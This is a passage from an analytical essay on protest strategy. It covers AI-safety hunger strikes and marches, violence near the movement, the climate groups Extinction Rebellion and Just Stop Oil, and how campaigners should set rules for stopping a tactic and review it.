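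Accounts differ on when Trazzi stopped, but he announced the end of his six-day strike on Thursday 11 September, writing, "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues." The San Francisco Standard reports that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. Sheremet, who had planned to fast for one to three weeks, was still fasting that Saturday but had stopped by the time Reichstadter ended his own strike after 30 days. Reichstadter later said that his "body was beginning to shut down".

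Morgan writes that neither company responded to the strikers, although Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered them. Amodei never met Reichstadter. Four months later, Hassabis gave an interviewer a weaker version of the answer Trazzi had wanted, but there is little evidence that the strike prompted it.

### Whether a hunger strike suited the target

Mikhail Samin, who also campaigns on the risks of AI, respected the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started. In an online debate with Trazzi, he argued that a hunger strike can be powerful when the demand is just, supporters are ready to press it, and the target will look like a villain unless it gives in. He didn't think AI companies would make big concessions to a few outsiders, or that the public would blame the companies for refusing. A hunger strike shows how seriously someone takes a danger but not why the danger is real,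 so people who had never worried about AI might just decide the strikers were strange.

Trazzi replied that this criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter, and Samin agreed. DeepMind could grant Trazzi's request at once without giving up much, but Samin objected that the promise would achieve little, because the other companies would almost certainly never agree to stop unless the US government made them. Samin thought it would be better to ask DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone. Other people in the debate thought the demand was clever because it was easy to grant, and a yes would be a publicity win for the campaign.

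Trazzi chose a better demand than Reichstadter, because DeepMind could meet it alone and everyone would know whether it had. But DeepMind also lost very little by refusing. Someone who had spoken to Trazzi before the strike argued that if he wasn't willing to die, the company could wait for him to stop, and if he did die, the cause would lose someone useful and the company still ought to ignore him. The most famous hunger strikers, such as the British suffragettes and the Irish republicans of 1981, were prisoners, and a government is responsible for people in its custody. A company has no such duty towards someone sitting outside its office. The AI strikers sensibly set limits to protect their health, so they could hope to win attention or sympathy but not to force a decision.

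Some people in the debate thought the stakes could justify almost any personal risk. One said they would be willing to die to reduce the chance of human extinction by a fairly small amount. Samin agreed in principle but thought that most people who believe they face this choice are mistaken, and that campaigners should assume a would-be martyr has miscalculated. This is a good rule, especially for frightened people making the calculation alone, because someone can use a guessed probability to justify self-sacrifice as easily as violence.

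They also disagreed about whether anyone could have known the effect beforehand. Samin thought campaigners could learn enough from past movements without trying a hunger strike. Another participant answered that most projects don't quite work but help people discover what does, and asked for recent examples of effective protest. Someone suggested Social Change Lab's literature reviews, which cover protest in general.

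The strikers could have learned from history that their leverage was weak, but not how many journalists would come. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, an online discussion of the first strike, a commenter who had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests was very uncertain about hunger strikes because they differ so much from the protests in the review. That degree of uncertainty seems reasonable.

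### How the predictions turned out

Samin and Trazzi agreed to look back at the end of the year. They and others had made a few predictions, but most were too vague to check properly. The "commenter" in the table took part in the discussion of Reichstadter's strike and was more hostile to the strike than the commenter who had reviewed the evidence.

| Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
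| The companies would not give in (Samin) | Correct during the strikes |
| Almost nobody outside sympathetic circles would notice (commenter) | Wrong: national news outlets covered the strikes |
| Other people would do the same (Trazzi, as a benefit; commenter, as a harm) | Correct: Sheremet joined Trazzi, and another activist began a strike in 2026 |
| Publicity would probably make the cause look more marginal (Samin) | Unknown: nobody seems to have surveyed the audience |
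| The London strike would do more good than harm (Trazzi) | Unknown: Trazzi named no measure beforehand |

Samin offered to change position somewhat if the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. The offer was fair, but neither of them defined "viral" or "good", so each could still claim to be right.

In January, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026) presented a 22-minute documentary as the best explanation of what the strike had achieved, and cited coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and support from DeepMind employees. The coverage is an output, and the employees' support would be an outcome only if the strike had changed what they thought or did. Samin doubted that it had, since some people at DeepMind were already extremely worried about AI. A better test than Trazzi's own film would be to ask the employees who spoke to him whether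 they later raised the issue with managers or signed the employees' letter of July 2026.

The prediction about imitation is the best supported. Trazzi said he was acting in support of Reichstadter, and Sheremet then joined Trazzi. Each new striker takes on the health risk, so whether the imitation was good depends on whether the later strikes achieve anything.

### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

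On 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. He was protesting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that Callender thought a strike lasting 40 days or more would damage the company's reputation.

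Callender promised to end the hunger strike if any of eight conditions was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could stop all AI research and training and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Governments could ratify a treaty that halts AI research, or California or the federal government could use executive powers to stop self-improving AI in the United States. The other four conditions were a better use of Callender's time, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, and health problems beyond limits Callender had set.

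The warning label is the most practical of these. Anthropic could add it without waiting for its rivals or a government, everyone could see whether it had, and the strike there would then end. Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI next. But a label wouldn't slow self-improving AI, and Anthropic had already warned investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity. The company can also see from several of the other conditions that it can just wait. That is no reason to drop the health limits, but it means the strike depends on bad publicity, and the company had just completed the biggest share sale of its kind in history.

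Sky Parker joined, planning to fast for four days, and several people sat with Callender around a table of empty plates at Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026). Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Callender, who is 22, was still outside the building on 2 December, the tenth day of the strike.

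On 30 November, the eighth day of the strike, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The timing alone does not show that the strike caused the delay. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and that he denied any incident was behind the delay. The delay could be extended in January.

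The delay doesn't meet any of Callender's eight conditions. If Anthropic decided on it before 23 November, the strike can't have been the cause, so an investigator should first ask when Anthropic made the decision. Companies rarely reschedule a training run within a week because of one person outside. Unless someone inside Anthropic says otherwise, the strike's only demonstrable effects are a small group of supporters and some coverage, mostly in the technology press.

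### An alleged assault and an attack on Sam Altman's home

In the autumn of 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, and began to broaden its message beyond extinction. Hall told a student newspaper that people "shut down" when they get too scared. Morgan reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, walked out of a planning meeting that November. He later came back and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. According to Hall, Kirchner said, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

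Kirchner apologised, Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared. A member of the group warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*, a judge issued a warrant on 21 November after Kirchner missed a court hearing, and OpenAI locked down its offices the same day. Callers told the police that he had threatened to kill people there, Goldman reports, but members of Stop AI said they knew of no specific threat. He was still missing in April 2026. Friends said he was under great stress and consumed by the fear that AI would hurt his sister.

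On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it. Nobody from PauseAI or Stop AI was involved, but the 20-year-old accused of the attack had posted in both groups' public forums. PauseAI said he had joined its server two years earlier and written 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

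Both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI had also condemned Kirchner's conduct, and Stop AI had reaffirmed its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore said that PauseAI US vets its volunteers and that the server belonged to the separate global organisation. Despite these distinctions, she had to spend part of the week answering questions about an attack on someone's home, while on her way to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress.

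Critics think the groups' message contributed to the violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose, even when nobody calls for violence. Weiss-Blatt pointed to the lockdown at OpenAI as an earlier warning sign. Some allies partly share this worry. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, told people to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027.

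Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said instead that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating groups that want regulation or a pause as though they wanted to destroy technology by force. Lubrano added that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns.

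Both claims could be true. Talk of extinction might frighten some people into considering violence, while organised groups dissuade some of them. Two men are far too few to show which effect is larger. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how often equally frightened people who never joined a group turn to violence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one attacker came from 50,000 forum users and five came from 5 million other people with the same fears. The rate among forum users would be 20 times as high. Even that wouldn't prove that the forum had radicalised anyone, because people already drawn to violence might be more likely to look for such a forum.

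These cases also don't show that civil disobedience leads to violence. Kaufmyn blocked the same company's doors as Kirchner and stayed nonviolent, and the Altman suspect is known only to have posted online. The cases do show the limits of a forum ban on discussing violence. The ban keeps such talk off the forum and makes the group's position clear, but the person who leaves may be the one who most needs someone to talk to.

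Stop AI seems to have recognised part of this problem. Morgan describes the group trying to strengthen its internal culture, with advice from members of Extinction Rebellion. Stop AI ended 2025 with a vigil at San Francisco's City Hall, where a speaker called the lives of AI company employees sacred.

### The marches of 2026

Most AI-safety protesters stayed within the law. On 21 March, Stop The AI Race gathered outside Anthropic, then marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi claimed it was the biggest AI-safety protest in US history, Futurism reports. Reichstadter and members of Stop AI, who practise civil disobedience, joined the march. A lawful march can bring together more of this small movement than a blockade can, because PauseAI US's rules forbid it from joining a blockade.

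Based on the published numbers, the crowds don't appear to have grown steadily after that. The London march in February had about 300 people at its peak, and Trazzi expected about 200 at the second San Francisco march, in July. On 19 November about 100 people protested in the rain outside Anthropic, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). PauseAI held its own rally two days later. These events took place in different cities and weather, so the numbers don't prove that the movement was shrinking, but they are evidence against the idea that protests would keep doubling.

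The marches also failed to win their main demand, since no company promised a conditional pause. They did attract some people who would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. That is a modest result, but a marcher gives up only an afternoon, while Kaufmyn lost two weeks of freedom and Reichstadter went without food for a month. Without evidence that the harsher tactics moved companies any further, the smaller sacrifice is a strong argument for marching.

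Supporters of civil disobedience can answer that arrests make news when marches don't. Police arrested some of the demonstrators at the protest on 19 November, the day Anthropic went public. Pho's (2026) headline, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported the arrests, while Digital Journal's quoted the protesters' fear of dying. The arrests may have brought more coverage, but they also displaced the message in at least one story. Someone could check this by counting the articles about each 2026 protest and how many of them explain what the protesters wanted.

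In December Pho described a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI-safety advocates and how willing they are to take drastic measures. People can believe that extinction may be close and still doubt that blocking a door or refusing food makes it less likely, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign of hypocrisy or timidity.

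## Deciding to stop or step back

Campaigners deciding whether to drop a tactic need the same estimates as those deciding whether to escalate. They also have to account for what they would lose by stopping, because people who have learned to organise protests drift away once the protests stop.

Groups also stop for reasons that have little to do with whether a tactic works, such as running out of volunteers. If they then call the ending a success, other movements may copy a tactic that achieved little. Two British climate groups stopped disrupting the public about two years apart and gave nearly opposite reasons. Extinction Rebellion (XR) said too little had changed, while Just Stop Oil said it had won.

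### Extinction Rebellion's change of tactics in 2023

At the start of 2023, Extinction Rebellion (XR) UK announced in *WE QUIT* that it would "temporarily shift away from public disruption as a primary tactic". XR still believed disruption had raised the alarm, but emissions were rising and the government was restricting protest. The group also thought that several simultaneous crises had made conditions for change unusually good. It wanted to attract people who would never risk arrest, and promised to put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks".

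Rising emissions were a poor reason for XR to drop roadblocks. It presumably meant global emissions, since Britain's had been falling for decades, and no British protest could have reversed the global rise in four years. The argument about numbers was better, because if roadblocks had already made the climate emergency familiar, more of them would add little awareness, while the risk of arrest would still keep most sympathisers at home.

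XR set a measurable target of bringing 100,000 people to Parliament from 21 April for a protest it called The Big One. The New York Review of Books describes the plan as an open-ended demonstration, which organisers placed in the tradition of the protests before the fall of the Berlin Wall. The protest lasted four days, and organisers put the turnout at about 60,000. That was large for a climate protest but well short of the target, and ministers didn't agree to XR's demands to end new fossil fuel licences and set up citizens' assemblies.

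The announcement had not said what XR would do if fewer people came, or how long "temporarily" meant, so the result didn't settle whether the change had been a mistake. XR still used some disruption. In June 2024 its members blocked the gates of Farnborough airport, which serves private jets. But the move away from obstructing ordinary commuters seems to have lasted.

It's also hard to tell whether the change improved the movement's reputation, because other groups carried on. Inside Climate News' *‘We Quit’* (2023) reports that several promised to do more, and quotes Just Stop Oil's scornful response, "It's 2023 and XR has quit". Newspaper readers would hardly have noticed a pause in the protests. A group that stops to repair its movement's image should first find out whether the others will stop too.

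### Just Stop Oil's claim of victory

Just Stop Oil announced on 27 March 2025 that it would be "hanging up the hi vis" (its orange vests) after a final protest in April. In the statement, which The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025) reprinted, the group said that its "initial demand to end new oil and gas is now government policy" and called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history.

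Whether the government had met Just Stop Oil's demand depends on how the demand is worded. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a promise not to license exploration of new fields, and it has kept that promise. But The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped* reports that the group had called for a halt to all new fossil fuel projects. That is a much bigger demand, because companies already hold licences for fields they haven't developed. Energy Voice's *Chancellor Rachel Reeves backs Jackdaw and Rosebank developments in North Sea* explains that Labour had promised to honour those licences. They cover Rosebank, Britain's largest untapped oilfield, with an estimated 300 to 500 million barrels. So in March 2025 Just Stop Oil could fairly say that ministers had stopped issuing new licences, but not that they had stopped new oil projects.

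It is harder to show that the group caused even the narrower change. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, opposed developing the Cambo oilfield in August 2021, six months before Just Stop Oil appeared. Earlier in 2021, the International Energy Agency had published a path to net zero that needed no new oil and gas fields. Starmer confirmed the licensing policy in June 2023, after more than a year of Just Stop Oil protests. The protests therefore can't have started Labour's doubts about new oil, though they may have strengthened them.

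In office, Labour gave reasons for its policy that would apply even without the protests. The UK government's *Building the North Sea's energy future* cites a 72 percent fall in oil and gas production between 1999 and 2023, and argues that jobs and energy security now depend on clean energy. The Week reports that the government strongly denies any link between the policy and the protests, though ministers seldom admit giving way to protesters.

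The party in power clearly mattered. The Conservative government approved Rosebank in September 2023, ten months after the motorway protests, and continued to support new licences, which Labour later ended. If the Conservatives had won in 2024, Just Stop Oil probably could not have claimed victory.

Other campaigners did more to delay the fields that already had licences. Greenpeace and Uplift challenged the approvals of the Rosebank oil field and the Jackdaw gas field in court. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in a separate case that a council should have considered the climate impact of new oil wells, and BBC's *UK government will not fight Rosebank oil field legal challenge* reports that ministers then declined to defend the two approvals. In January 2025 a Scottish court found both unlawful because the assessments had left out emissions from burning the fuel. Labour's licensing policy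 was already a year old when the Supreme Court ruled, so the rulings can't explain it. But they forced the developers to apply again, according to MarineLink's *British Government Approval for Rosebank Oilfield Expected by End of Year* (2026), and nobody has shown that a blockade delayed either field.

Just Stop Oil may have made Labour's promise harder to drop by keeping oil licences in the news. Showing more than that would require testimony from a Labour adviser or a policy paper that treated the protests as a reason to act. The group's conclusion that "resistance works" goes well beyond the evidence.

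### Whether prison ended the campaign

The rival account is that the police and courts stopped Just Stop Oil. The previous government had created offences of locking on, tunnelling and interfering with key national infrastructure, and had revised the law of public nuisance, which AEJ UK's *Just Stop Oil stops?* lists among the new risks to protesters. In July 2024 a judge sentenced the group's co-founder Roger Hallam to five years and four others to four years each for planning the M25 protests. Berglund (2024), in *In the UK, a dangerous escalation in the criminalization of climate protests*, called these record sentences a direct consequence of the new laws. The Court of Appeal shortened some of them in March 2025, the month the group announced its end. By then, according to Just Stop Oil, police had arrested 3,300 people and more than 180 had spent time in prison.

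Senior members of Just Stop Oil denied that the crackdown had anything to do with the decision, according to the BBC's *Has Just Stop Oil really stopped throwing soup?*. They might be telling the truth, but they also had a reason to deny it, because admitting it would have signalled to ministers that prison deters protesters.

If the group stopped because it had won, it should have done so when Labour took office in July 2024. Anna Holland, one of the two people who threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, told Cardiff Journalism that it probably should have stopped then instead of "petering out". It continued until April 2025, after moving on to demand an international treaty to end fossil fuel use. No government had met that demand when the group stopped.

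Exhaustion would also fit the timing. Graeme Hayes, a sociologist who has followed the group for years, says in e-mc2.gr's *What next for climate activism* that such organisations are not built to last, because constant conflict wears their members out. XR and Insulate Britain had followed the same pattern. Another researcher thought the main problem was recruitment, since some supporters were in prison and others were put off. Records of how many people volunteered each month would help distinguish these explanations. A sharp drop after July 2024 would point to the prison sentences, and a steady decline from 2023 to exhaustion. Without those records, it seems likely that prison and exhaustion both contributed, and that Labour's policy gave the group a good moment to stop.

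Fear of prison can be a sound reason to stop using a tactic, even if it works. Suppose a group thinks its blockades add 4 percentage points to its chance of winning, and that a gain of 1 point would justify the fines its members face. If judges start imposing years in prison, the group may decide that it would need a gain of 6 points, so the blockades would no longer be worth the risk even though they are as effective as before.

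Some activists would object that stopping encourages governments to imprison protesters. This is a real disadvantage, and a movement that expects to protest for decades should take it into account. But the people who go to prison to prevent it should decide whether doing so is worthwhile. Harsh sentences can also win sympathy, as the arrests in Birmingham did, though a movement can't rely on this when much of the public dislikes its tactics.

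### What happened after Just Stop Oil stopped

The licensing policy has held so far. Full Fact's *Has the government issued new licences to explore new oil and gas* (2026) found that the regulator had issued no exploration licence since 24 May 2024, before Labour took office. A bill introduced in November 2026 would remove the regulator's power to issue them. It would also create "transitional" certificates that allow drilling next to existing fields but not new exploration.

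The larger demand has done worse. In October 2026 ministers approved production at Jackdaw. According to Grenada Chronicle's *Why is the UK delaying a decision on Rosebank oil until 2027?* (2026), they have put off the decision on Rosebank until 2027, and nearly 100 Labour MPs are urging them to reject it while other Labour MPs, unions and the industry are urging them to approve it.

Just Stop Oil resumed protesting on 2 September 2026, when about 60 activists blocked the road outside Parliament after the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised the possibility of more North Sea extraction. Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months* (2026) reports that the activists wanted the government to reject all further developments and now considered an end to new licences insufficient. Returning was reasonable when the policy looked weaker. But if the group had said in 2025 which decisions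 would bring it back, ministers would have had a reason to avoid those decisions.

Prosecutions continued throughout. In September 2025 a court in Guildford acquitted three people who had climbed the M25 gantries. The next month six others were convicted at Southwark after the judge ruled out every legal defence, as Just Stop Oil reported. In January 2026 a court in Amersham convicted two more, even though the judge had let them argue that they had a reasonable excuse (Just Stop Oil). Two supporters received suspended sentences in September for spraying an Oxford library building with paint almost three years earlier (Just Stop Oil, 2026).

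Campaigners who count only the arrests on the day will therefore underestimate the consequences of an action. They also can't predict the punishment well, since courts reached different verdicts on protests from the same week and the law may change. In August 2026 the human rights group Liberty warned that further restrictions, including measures against "cumulative disruption", were silencing climate protest (Mortimer, 2026, *Where Are the Climate Protests?*).

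### Rules to set before acting

A group can avoid some of these arguments by wording its goal so that an outsider can check whether it has been met. The goal "an end to new oil" allowed a dispute about Rosebank that "the regulator can no longer grant licences, and ministers have rejected Rosebank" would have prevented.

The group also needs to name a result that would make it stop, and a date. Just Stop Oil paused its M25 protests in November 2022 to give the government time to consider its responsibilities, according to The Drop's *Just Stop Oil stops protests on M25* (2022). Its statement included no deadline. The pause also relieved the pressure on ministers before they had conceded anything.

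Campaigners who set no date for judging a tactic can keep extending the trial until they get good news, then count it as proof that the tactic works. They will usually get some even if the tactic is useless. If such a tactic has a 20 percent chance each quarter of being followed by something encouraging, such as a friendly remark from a minister, there is a 59 percent chance that this will happen at least once in a year (1 − 0.80⁴).

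The person who designed the campaign is a poor choice to apply the rule for stopping. A small group could ask two members who didn't organise the action, or a trusted person from another organisation, to do it instead. It could also agree that the tactic ends on the review date unless a majority votes to continue, so that nobody has to propose giving up. People facing trial should have a say in any action that could affect their case, but it's unfair to make them judge whether their own sacrifice worked.

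Groups need a faster rule for harm, because a review in three months can't help someone who needs an ambulance today. Just Stop Oil had a policy of moving aside for emergency vehicles with their sirens and blue lights on. Anyone at the protest can apply this rule at once, but protesters may not see an ambulance stuck far back in the traffic, and people on a motorway gantry can't clear the road by stepping aside. A stricter rule would end an action as soon as the organisers lose the ability to let emergency vehicles through. Groups should also end an action immediately, without a vote, if a participant threatens or hurts anyone.

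The group should publish what would count as success but keep its date for giving up private, because a target that knew the date could wait until then. It can give the date to an outsider who will make sure the group keeps to it.

### Why people break their own rules

A sunk cost is money or effort you can't recover. It shouldn't affect the next decision, but it often does. In one experiment, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave random discounts to people buying season tickets at a university theatre. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 4.1 of their five tickets, compared with 3.3 for those with a discount. The difference faded later in the season. Other field experiments haven't always found this effect. In Zambia, paying more for water disinfectant didn't make households more likely to use it.

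People may persist with a failing course more because they chose it than because of what they have already put into it. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to allocate money between a company's divisions. When a division did badly, students who had chosen it gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice from someone else. This supports having campaigns reviewed by people who didn't plan them.

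There is less evidence from real movements. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American utopian communities from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and found that those that demanded sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol or sex, more often survived for 25 years. Sacrifice may have strengthened members' commitment, but strict communities may also have attracted people who were already more committed. None of these studies observed protesters deciding whether to stop.

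Someone who has spent a year in prison for a campaign has a strong reason to believe that it worked, and friends will hesitate to tell them it didn't. Continuing can then feel like loyalty to them. A fairer way to honour the sacrifice is to ask what the movement gained from it. If the campaign is now well known, or its members have learned to work together, that may improve its chances and should count in the decision. The year in prison itself shouldn't count, because neither stopping nor continuing will give it back.

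### A written review for one campaign

A review can fit on one page, as in this invented example. A group holds a lawful weekly picket outside an AI company's office, asking the company to let independent evaluators test its models before release. On 1 March the group writes down three predictions and agrees to end the picket if the company hasn't replied by 31 May. Two members who didn't organise the picket fill in the last two columns.

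| Prediction | Deadline | Observed result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 people come each week, on average | 30 April | 34 came | Don't add a second weekly picket |
| At least five employees agree to talk | 31 May | Seven agreed | Keep meeting them |
| The company answers the request in writing | 31 May | No answer | End the picket |

The group had also written down that there was a 40 percent chance that pickets work on this company. It expected a 50 percent chance of a reply if they do and 10 percent if they don't. With no reply, its belief should fall from 40 to about 27 percent:

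0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.20 / 0.74 ≈ 0.27

This doesn't prove that pickets are useless. Some members will want to continue because seven employees agreed to talk, and they have a point, since the group predicted that result too. The reviewers could ask the employees why they agreed. If most say it was the picket, the group has a reason to hold another one later, with a new prediction and a new date. If news coverage of the issue persuaded them instead, the volunteers' Fridays are better spent on something else.
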